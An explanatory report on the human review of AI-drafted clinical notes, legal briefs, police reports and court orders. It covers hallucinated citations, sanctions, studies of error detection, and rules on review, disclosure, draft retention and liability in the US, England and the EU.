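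The drafts also contained six omissions. Physicians had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for those cases. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were not very important. It could also mean that doctors and software tend to overlook the same things, which would make a doctor a poor check on the software. The researchers did not report how often physicians restored a missing item when they edited the draft.

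Three other emergency physicians then rated all the notes on a five-point scale, without knowing which were which:

| | Handwritten note | AI draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median writing time | 69.5 seconds | | 32.0 seconds |

The edited drafts were better than the handwritten notes on every measure and took less than half the time. Some of the time saved must be due to practice, since the physicians always wrote by hand first and already knew the cases when they saw the drafts.

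Editing made the drafts more concise but appears to have made them slightly less complete and less correct. This apparent decline may be an artefact, because the raters saw each unedited draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and agreed with one another less about correctness than about any other quality. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a case, the edited and unedited drafts no longer differed clearly in completeness or correctness. In that analysis, the edited drafts were still clearly better than the handwritten notes, but only in usefulness. Even so, a doctor can make a good draft worse, for example by cutting a detail that the next doctor needs.

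Five of the six physicians also stayed close to the AI's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes had an average word overlap of 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with what the same physicians had written by hand. The remaining physician's edited notes overlapped about equally with both, so drafts influence some physicians' wording more than others'.

Doctors have dictated notes to speech-recognition software for years, and studies found fewer clinically significant errors in these notes after people had reviewed them. Those results are only a rough guide to AI scribes. A doctor who dictates has chosen every word himself, so a wrong one stands out, and hospitals often paid a transcriptionist to correct the text before he saw it. A doctor with an AI scribe did not write the sentences and is usually the only person who reviews them.

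### Errors in notes written by hand

An error rate in signed AI notes means little without the rate in the notes they replace, because doctors also omit facts and make mistakes when they write notes themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of clinicians' own notes in which the 53 notes from one collection averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, including those that were not material.

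That standard was strict, since a good note leaves out much of what people say. The count also can't be compared with the error rates for AI notes in the census, which used a different process to decide what counted as an error. The count still shows that a doctor's own note is a poor model of completeness.

Human notes scored well above raw AI drafts in the Veterans Health Administration's test, but in Seoul, edited AI drafts scored above notes doctors wrote themselves. The two tests used different software, kinds of note and raters. The Seoul test is closer to the choice a hospital faces, because it compares the notes doctors would sign with and without AI. But its doctors were not treating patients at the time, and it covered short discharge notes drawn from existing records, so there was no conversation for the software to transcribe wrongly.

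## What lawyers, police officers and judges do with drafts before they sign

A false allergy entry can stay in a patient's chart for years before anyone notices it. A court brief, by contrast, goes straight to an opposing lawyer who is paid to find fault with it. Much of its source material is public, so the lawyer can look up every case the brief cites and has good reason to tell the judge if one doesn't exist. The judge may then describe the failure in a published ruling.

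These rulings often explain individual failures better than the clinical studies do, because judges can question lawyers under oath about who wrote a brief and who checked it. But the rulings don't show how often review fails. When a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, nobody outside the firm hears about it. No one counts the filings that lawyers reviewed properly, so 500 published failures could come from 5,000 AI-drafted briefs or from five million.

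The rulings also over-represent invented cases, because it is easy to prove that a case doesn't exist. When a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for, the two sides usually argue about it, as they did long before AI.

### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known list of AI hallucinations in legal filings. The list had 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

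Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court did more than mention AI in passing and concluded, at least by implication, that one side had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the judge allegedly used AI but nobody confirmed it, and calls this a judgement call. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

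Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database as of 10 October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Some entries record only a warning, and 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. Courts usually did not establish which tool the lawyer had used, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

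The worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, especially as AI use seems to have kept growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

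However, the latest totals may rise, because Charlotin relies partly on referrals and some decisions probably reach him late. Judges may also write less about a problem that is no longer new. Decisions lag behind the filings they concern, sometimes by eight months or more, so a fall in 2026 may partly reflect how lawyers worked in 2025.

Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but a list of failures can't settle it.

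British counts depend just as much on which cases are included. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee reports that his tracker reached 100 UK cases on 28 October 2026, including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

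### From *Mata v. Avianca* to the rulings of 2026

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them. They went back to ChatGPT for copies of the opinions, which were also fabricated, and submitted those without checking a law library or database.

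In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, both for the original brief and for defending it after they had reason to doubt it.

The leading English case on AI hallucinations is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which arose from a housing dispute. A barrister instructed by a law centre cited five fake authorities (Regan, 2025, *The insider*). She could not explain to the court's satisfaction how this had happened (Mosby, *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of*). Many people suspected AI, but Regan writes that there was no accepted explanation of where the cases came from, so AI may not have produced them.

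The Divisional Court, a panel of senior High Court judges, took up the matter alongside a second case in June 2025. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* notes that the judges stressed leadership, training and regulation as well as each lawyer's responsibility. Lawyers kept citing invented cases. In 2026, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, so a lawyer may pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot.

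Vaquill AI summarises the main such cases that American appeals courts dealt with in 2026. In *Farris* (April), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June), the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they corrected their filing.

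The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how badly a lawyer reviewed the draft, because judges also consider how honest the lawyer was afterwards.

Lawyers can be as careless in correcting a draft as they were in checking it the first time. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The monetary penalty of $110,204.38 is the largest for an American lawyer in the database, though such figures can include the other side's costs as well as fines. The lawyers' correction was like deleting a bad source link from a clinical note but keeping the unsupported statement.

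### Two briefs, step by step

The review broke down in two other cases. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a personal injury case in Louisiana.

| | New York | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the brief | The lawyer, with cases from an internet search and three rounds of AI review | Claude, an AI chatbot, for the lawyer |
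| Who had to check it | The lawyer | The lawyer, who also had a law clerk |
| Checks before filing | The three AI reviews | The clerk found invented quotations in the first draft |
| The step he skipped | Checking the cited cases himself | Reviewing the draft after Claude had corrected it |
| Errors in the filed brief | 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist | Seven quotations were invented or misrepresented |
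| Result | The client lost by default, and the court awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs | $1,000 fine and a three-hour course |

Having software reread a brief does not replace looking up its citations, though the New York lawyer may have thought his three reviews were thorough. The invented cases may even have entered the text during those reviews. Looking up all 60 cases in a database, at three minutes each, would have taken him three hours and exposed the 14 fakes. He would have needed more time to read the real cases and check the quotations.

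He then made the same mistake twice more, despite a direct warning from Judge Katherine Polk Failla. When she ordered him to explain the brief, his response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he submitted a proposed reply that cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026, she found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client. She wrote that submitting cases without reading them would have broken the rules whether or not he used AI, and she did not object to the use of AI itself.

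In Louisiana, a clerk caught invented quotations in a draft, but the lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the new version unread. The clerk had reviewed only the old version. Software that ties each sign-off to one version of a draft would have cancelled the clerk's review as soon as Claude changed anything.

Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found the seven false quotations himself while considering the motion. He still granted part of it, because a legal argument can be correct even if the quotations supporting it are false.

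### Opponents, colleagues and borrowed logins

Courts expect more than one person to look at a filing, but the extra reviewers can fail too.

Opposing lawyers also miss errors, even though they have the strongest motive to check. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in an appeal. He denied using AI and said he had copied the passage from another brief, which he could no longer find. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear in an Adversary’s* (2026) reports that the judges also criticised the opposing side, more mildly, for not catching the errors.

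The fake citations in *Dec* supported the standard of review, the rule for how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. Both sides agreed on that rule, so the opponent had little reason to look up the cases. Opponents probably check disputed points much more carefully than agreed ones, so errors in the routine parts of a brief are the least likely to be caught. In another 2026 case, *Prince Global*, the opposing lawyers noticed invented citations in an emergency motion. They told the side that filed it, which reported the errors to the court and credited the opposing lawyers with finding them.

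A colleague's signature may add little if he gets the draft too late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware brief that three lawyers were responsible for. One was local counsel, a lawyer based in the state who works with a team from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The judge found that all three had violated professional rules but sanctioned only the other two. That seems fair to the local counsel, but one of the three lawyers who should have caught errors before they reached the court had almost no time to do so.

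Sometimes the person whose name is on a filing has not seen it. In the *LiveVideo* case in New York, a lawyer let other people use his login for the court's filing system to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. One brief still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", which anyone who read it before filing would probably have noticed. Because the login did not show who was using it, the lawyer's typed signature was no evidence that he had reviewed the papers.

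### Trials with law students

Unlike court cases, which leave out every brief that went well, controlled trials include all the work that participants hand in. So far, though, the participants have mostly been law students.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned students to work with or without GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It found large and consistent gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

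A later trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, comes closer to showing what errors are left in finished work. Students completed six legal tasks of the kind a junior lawyer might get. For each task they had either no AI, Vincent AI (a research tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers) or o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The March 2025 working paper had 127 participants, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

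Vincent and o1-preview both substantially improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent had roughly the same hallucination rate as work done without AI, whereas o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% across five tasks.

The result for Vincent is encouraging, but it could mean either that the tool invented very little or that the students removed what it invented. The trial cannot provide a detection rate because it gave students a tool rather than a draft with known errors. Students using o1-preview produced better analysis but missed at least some of the model's hallucinations and handed in false statements, so a supervisor who judged the work by the strength of its argument might have trusted it too much.

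The researchers registered the trial in December 2024 (Barry, 2024, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*), so the results describe tools from about that time. Students in an experiment also have no client, opponent or judge to fear. A practising lawyer has more reason to check a draft but often has less time to do it.

A newer trial at the University of Minnesota tested whether AI weakens people's own legal reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI reports that it involved about 100 students and that the researchers posted it in April 2026. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The result surprised the researchers and is some evidence against the worry that people who let AI write a first draft will understand the material less well, and so check it less well.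 But *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* also covers risks from using AI to revise legal analysis, which is what the Louisiana lawyer did.

### Two judges' orders

Opposing lawyers can check a brief, but they don't see a judge's order until the judge issues it. In the summer of 2025, two federal district judges withdrew rulings after the parties pointed out errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain. Their replies came out that October.

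Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued his decision on 30 June. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals wrote that his chambers already prohibited this, but that he had stated the policy only verbally. He attributed the release of the decision to human error.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that his order of 20 July named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. The order also misquoted the law. His chambers had no rules on AI, and a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to pull together information from the case file. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff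 members led to error-riddled* reports that Wingate told the Senate the order was an early draft that had not been through his chambers' standard review.

Both judges had nevertheless signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). A sign-off step that requires only a signature would have accepted both rulings. To block them, it would have had to require evidence that the earlier steps were done, such as confirmation from whoever had checked the citations.

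Their new safeguards go some way towards this. Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders* reports that Neals put his ban in writing and introduced several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review, with a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final draft. The printing is old-fashioned but well aimed at invented cases, because a clerk cannot print an opinion that does not exist. (He could print one that ChatGPT wrote, as happened in *Mata*, so the copy has to come from a proper source.)

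The Administrative Office of the US Courts has issued interim guidance on AI, and Grassley has called for formal rules. He argues that judges, like lawyers, cannot excuse errors by blaming their staff. A rule alone might not be enough, since the intern in New Jersey broke an existing one.

During the state's appeal, the judges discovered that Wingate's replacement order still cited a nonexistent decision, and that he had incorporated that order into a later, longer-lasting injunction. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan commentary, quotes the appeals court calling the proceedings "a botch job". Wingate had maintained that the original errors were clerical and did not affect his reasoning, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The court disagreed, and on 22 October 2026 it threw out the injunction and ordered that another judge take over the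 case.

The corrected order still contained the invented decision, even though the order had already drawn national attention before it was corrected. A reviewer who is fixing the errors people have complained about may not reread the rest.

Dechert also reports that an Oklahoma state judge admitted to using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order with two invented citations. In the December 2025 survey of federal judges, almost none reported drafting with AI. The survey may miss drafting by staff, because judges can report only what they know about, and the intern in New Jersey had not told anyone.

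### Police reports and Draft One

Police reports have no public source like case law, and the officer who signs one is often a witness to the events in it. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells the best-known drafting tool, Draft One. It works like this:

1. The officer uploads the audio from his body camera.
2. A version of ChatGPT turns the audio into a draft of the narrative, the part of the report that describes what happened.
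3. The officer edits the draft and fills in the blanks that the software has left.
4. He makes whatever declaration his department requires, which does not always disclose the use of AI.
5. He exports the text and submits the report.

Like a clinician using an AI scribe, the officer has to add anything he saw but did not mention aloud, and notice where the software has misinterpreted the audio. Suppose a bystander shouts "He's got a knife!" and the software writes in the draft that the suspect had a knife. The officer saw no knife, but he is at the end of a long shift and submits the report without correcting it. At the trial eight months later, the defence lawyer asks where the knife came from. The officer may not remember whether he wrote that sentence or only left it in.

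Draft One does not save the first draft or record which parts of the final report AI wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised this in an investigation published in July 2025. It argued that if a report contains a mistake or a lie, nobody will be able to tell from the record whether the officer or the AI was responsible. An officer can also generate several drafts from the same recording, and EFF points out that there is no way to check later whether the software interpreted the audio differently each time.

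Axon has promoted its audit log as the main answer to concerns about transparency. EFF obtained examples of the log and found that they revealed little about how officers used the tool. A log can record that an officer created a draft at 23:10 and exported it at 23:14, which would expose a very quick review, but without the draft nobody can see what the officer changed.

Police departments that keep only the final report are less able than hospitals to study their own reviewers. The University of California hospitals could compare AI drafts with signed notes because both had been kept. Without the draft, a department cannot calculate even an edit rate. It could still compare the report with the recording and count the remaining errors, but it would not know how many the officer had corrected or added. EFF wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence beyond anecdotes about whether the technology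 works.

If the police saved the first draft, defence lawyers could ask for it and question the officer about every change. An officer who had corrected a serious error might have to explain it in court, even though he had done what a reviewer should. But he could also use the draft to show that he had caught the error.

Officers can also use general chatbots that no department has set up for this work. In an English assault case reported in November 2026, an officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement, which is meant to be the person's own account of how a crime has affected them. He wanted the "most tear-jerking" version that would achieve the highest sentence. Such an instruction can lead the software to add material that isn't in the source, so even a careful comparison afterwards would start from a bad draft.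 The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the officer's force removed him from frontline duty.

Some prosecutors have decided not to rely on officers' review. EFF reports that the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, told police it would not accept narratives produced with the help of AI. The office expects the products to improve and may change its mind. For now, its ban depends largely on officers being honest about how they wrote a report. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told a reporter in 2024 that they had no way to search for their AI-drafted reports, and they gave EFF the same answer six months later.

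## What the law and professional rules ask of the person who signs

King County prosecutors refuse police reports written with the help of AI. California regulates such reports instead, and its law is one of several recent rules for people who sign AI drafts. These rules can require human review, disclosure of AI use, retention of drafts and logs, or software that makes review workable. Most require review, disclosure or both, and very few address software design.

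| Rule | Who it covers | Status in November 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England's scribe guidance | Health and care organisations in England | Current guidance (version 3) | Review |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | In force since September 2025 | Review and disclosure |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | Anyone filing papers in an American federal civil case | In force | Review |
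| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 | American lawyers | Advice, published July 2024 | Review |
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | In force since January 2025 | Disclosure, unless a licensed provider reviews the message |
| AI orders of individual American courts | People filing in those courts | In force, but they vary | Disclosure, sometimes with certification |
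| Civil Justice Council's final report | English civil cases | Recommendations only | A named lawyer, and declarations from witnesses and experts |
| California SB 524 | Californian police | In force since January 2026 | Review, disclosure and retention |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Design |

### Review by a person

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to "ensure users review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". Filing a note in the record is one such action, so approval should come first. If an AI scribe filed the note of a call about a rash immediately and the doctor was asked to approve it that evening, the practice would not be following the guidance.

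Organisations also have to train staff, treat automation bias as a risk and audit their notes, using data they collect independently of the manufacturer. But the guidance does not specify how thorough a review has to be, or whether the doctor should look at the transcript. It suggests asking suppliers whether the user has manual control over what the product writes into other systems. That is close to asking whether the user must approve text before it enters the record, but NHS England does not require a particular answer. Its registry of scribe suppliers is also a weak check, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England endorses none of them.

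Texas made review a legal duty in SB 1188. Health practitioners may use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, only if they review every record created with it, following the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use it. Because the law refers to diagnosis, an AI scribe that only writes down what the doctor said may fall outside it.

The main American rule for lawyers, Rule 11, long predates generative AI. A lawyer who files a paper certifies that, to the best of his knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. Looking up a case takes minutes, so he has little excuse for citing an invented one. It is less clear whether he has to reread a 212-page deposition to check an AI summary, particularly if the hearing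 is the next day.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says lawyers should give AI output an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if he has already checked some of the summaries against the contracts and found them accurate. The opinion is only advice, and each state sets its own binding rules.

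NHS England wants a person to review every output. Checking a sample is more realistic for thousands of contracts, but a small test is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that gets one summary in ten wrong has a 12% chance of getting every summary right in a test of 20, and the result may no longer apply if the vendor updates the tool the following week.

### Disclosure that AI helped

California's AB 3030 applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

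This exception gives clinics a reason to have someone check messages, but it sets no standard for how well they check. Many of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent flawed drafts unedited. If those had been real messages in California, the patients would have received them without a disclaimer, as long as the physicians had read them.

In England, patients should know about the ambient scribe whether or not a doctor reviews its notes. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that explicit consent is not necessary for a patient's own care but that transparency is essential. Informing patients about the recording does not let the next doctor know whether anyone checked a particular note.

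American courts disagree about whether lawyers should disclose AI use. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, quotes two of the stricter rules. In the Northern District of Texas, lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on its first page. Judge José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, also requires lawyers to name the tool, identify the passages it generated and certify the accuracy of "each and every citation to the law or the record".

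His order is unusually useful because it mentions the record. In the warehouse case, a lawyer would have to check the brief's citation to page 87 of the deposition and would discover the overstatement about the guard rail. But the certification covers only what the brief cites, so it would not lead the lawyer to the witness's admission on page 143.

English judges take a more relaxed view of lawyers' own drafting. Under their October 2025 guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, although this depends on context. The Civil Justice Council's interim report noted that AI is becoming so common in legal software that lawyers may find it hard to say where they used it. The council also worried that declaring AI use might lead to more questions and delay.

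The Council issued its final report on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) sets out different recommendations for each type of document:

- **Pleadings and written arguments:** no declaration of AI use, but a specific legal professional must take responsibility for the document.
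- **Statements by witnesses of fact:** a declaration that AI has not generated or influenced the substantive content. Statements that lawyers prepare and sign for procedural or interim purposes are exempt.
- **Expert reports:** a declaration if AI has generated or influenced the substantive content, with enough detail for others to scrutinise the evidence.

None of this binds anyone until the rule-makers amend the court rules.

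The stricter approach to witnesses makes sense because a witness's account should come from his own memory, whereas a lawyer can adopt an argument that an AI drafted. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant may emphasise some events over others or make one event sound like the cause of another. The employee could then check every sentence, find no obvious error and still sign an account he would not have written himself.

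The recommendations cover only civil cases, so they would not have applied to the police officer who asked Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that, in a different criminal case, the Court of Appeal suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the criminal rules committee consider regulating AI too.

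### Keeping the first draft

California's law on AI-drafted police reports requires review, disclosure and retention of the evidence. It applies when AI drafts a report's narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to a legal summary titled *SB 524*. Each report must identify the AI program and include this sentence, quoted in an analysis by the California Legislature: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to verify that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct, according to PolicyRisk.

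The retention rules are more unusual. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025) requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also have an audit trail that identifies the person who used AI and, according to PolicyRisk, any video or audio used for the report. EFF supported the bill partly because a saved draft makes it easier to see which parts the officer wrote. A department could also use saved drafts to calculate an edit rate.

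Under the law, only the official report counts as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer should not be able to present the AI's first version as the officer's earlier account. This partly addresses the worry that corrections will be used against the officer, though the lawyer might still ask why the officer changed the draft.

The duty to keep only the first draft may leave a gap. An officer who generates three versions from the same recording and submits an edited copy of the third may not have to keep the second or third draft. The minimum audit trail also shows little about how well he reviewed the draft. To measure that, an agency would have to record more than the law requires, such as when the officer opened the draft and whether he replayed the footage.

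### Design, and when a scribe is a medical device

Medical device law could require manufacturers to show that their AI scribes are safe, but most British scribes probably won't be covered. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published by the UK's medicines and devices regulator on 29 July, explains that whether a scribe counts as a device depends on its intended purpose. A scribe is not a device if it is meant to transcribe or summarise a visit, draft a letter, suggest clinical codes to match terms used in the conversation, or prepare medication list entries for a clinician to confirm.

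According to the MHRA, a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, even if a doctor reviews the suggestions. So is an ordinary scribe whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and so is an agent that saves transcripts without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them.

All five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices include clinician review, but the regulator does not ask the makers of those products to show that the review works. It is also unclear how the MHRA would treat a scribe that filed unreviewed notes and did nothing else, because the agent in its examples both skips review and orders tests. Using a scribe that way in an NHS organisation would still go against NHS England's guidance.

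BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the MHRA's decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians calls for continued oversight in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. Scribes outside device law are still partly regulated, because the NHS requires suppliers of all its digital products to meet a clinical safety standard. England's health safety investigators have also opened an investigation, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

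The MHRA says manufacturers should first reduce risks through design, because warnings are the lowest level of risk reduction. The maker of an AI scribe could apply this by having the software leave the allergy field blank when the audio is unclear, rather than relying only on a warning above the note for the doctor to check it carefully.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

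Most scribes probably fall outside Article 14. Under the Act's 2024 text, medical AI is high-risk mainly when it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs certification by an outside body. The EU has its own device rules, but there is a good argument that a scribe used only to document visits is not a device under them either.

The Act's high-risk list also includes AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A judge's research tool could therefore be high-risk while a lawyer's drafting tool is not, even if both use the same language model.

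The EU has postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum detection rate. A manufacturer might try to comply by training doctors on automation bias and putting a reminder on the screen, although general reminders seem to do little.

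### The dispute over responsibility

Hardly anyone defends a signer who never opened the draft. The harder case is the doctor or lawyer who read it and missed something.

The argument for holding the signer responsible is that nobody else was in a position to check. A doctor, unlike the software vendor, heard the patient mention penicillin, and a lawyer can open the deposition to the cited page. If signers could blame the software, they would have less reason to look. The Civil Justice Council similarly worried that requiring lawyers to name their AI tools might make people think responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool. The Council concluded in its final report that using AI does not transfer responsibility to the technology provider, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

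In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm by promising that a person will check the results, and because they shift blame for errors from the agency or vendor to that person.

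Green wanted the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. For a clinic buying an AI scribe, an equivalent rule might require a trial with planted errors. If the clinic's doctors caught only a third of them, it could not present sign-off as its main safeguard.

One reply is that Green was writing about a different task. Government algorithms often predict something the official can't look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, while a person checking a record can compare it with a source. This reply is strong for invented cases, which a lawyer can detect by searching a database, but weaker for omissions, which the clinicians in the *CARE* study often missed even with the source in front of them.

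Defenders of signer responsibility can also point out that the law usually requires only reasonable care. A doctor who missed an error that most careful doctors would miss may not have been negligent. But the people judging him will be looking at one wrong allergy entry that has already been pointed out, whereas he had 30 fields to check and a full waiting room. They may find it hard to believe that a careful doctor could have missed it.

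One can accept Green's argument and still blame careless signers. A practice could discipline a doctor for signing each note in three seconds and still be at fault itself if it gave him no more time than that. The vendor could also be at fault if it knew that its scribe often left allergies out of notes and told nobody. Most of the rules above cover the signer's duty in much more detail than the practice's or the vendor's. NHS England is a partial exception, since it expects organisations to train staff and monitor the product.

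### Who pays for an error

Responsibility for the text and liability for compensation can fall on different parties. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted, with limited case law". If a patient is harmed and no other liable party can be established, or the supplier lacks enough cover, the claim may fall on the NHS trust or primary care provider, because it has a duty of care that it cannot pass to a contractor (a "non-delegable" duty). The trust or provider could still take legal action against the supplier, so NHS England advises organisations to settle each side's liability in the contract. The contract should also cover changes the organisation makes, such as its own note templates.

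A doctor may have to explain an error to his employer or regulator even though the organisation compensates the patient. His position is probably weaker if he chose the AI scribe himself. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check that their organisation has approved a product before they use it.

English lawyers may soon have more guidance on liability for AI harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, has drafted a legal statement on the subject (Pratt, 2026, *Lawyers using AI*). Such a statement can influence judges but doesn't bind them.

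In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed privacy class action filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that the health system used Abridge's AI scribe to record his visit without his consent, and that his note said he had consented. If he is right, a clinician who remembered the start of the visit could have recognized that statement as unsupported and removed it.

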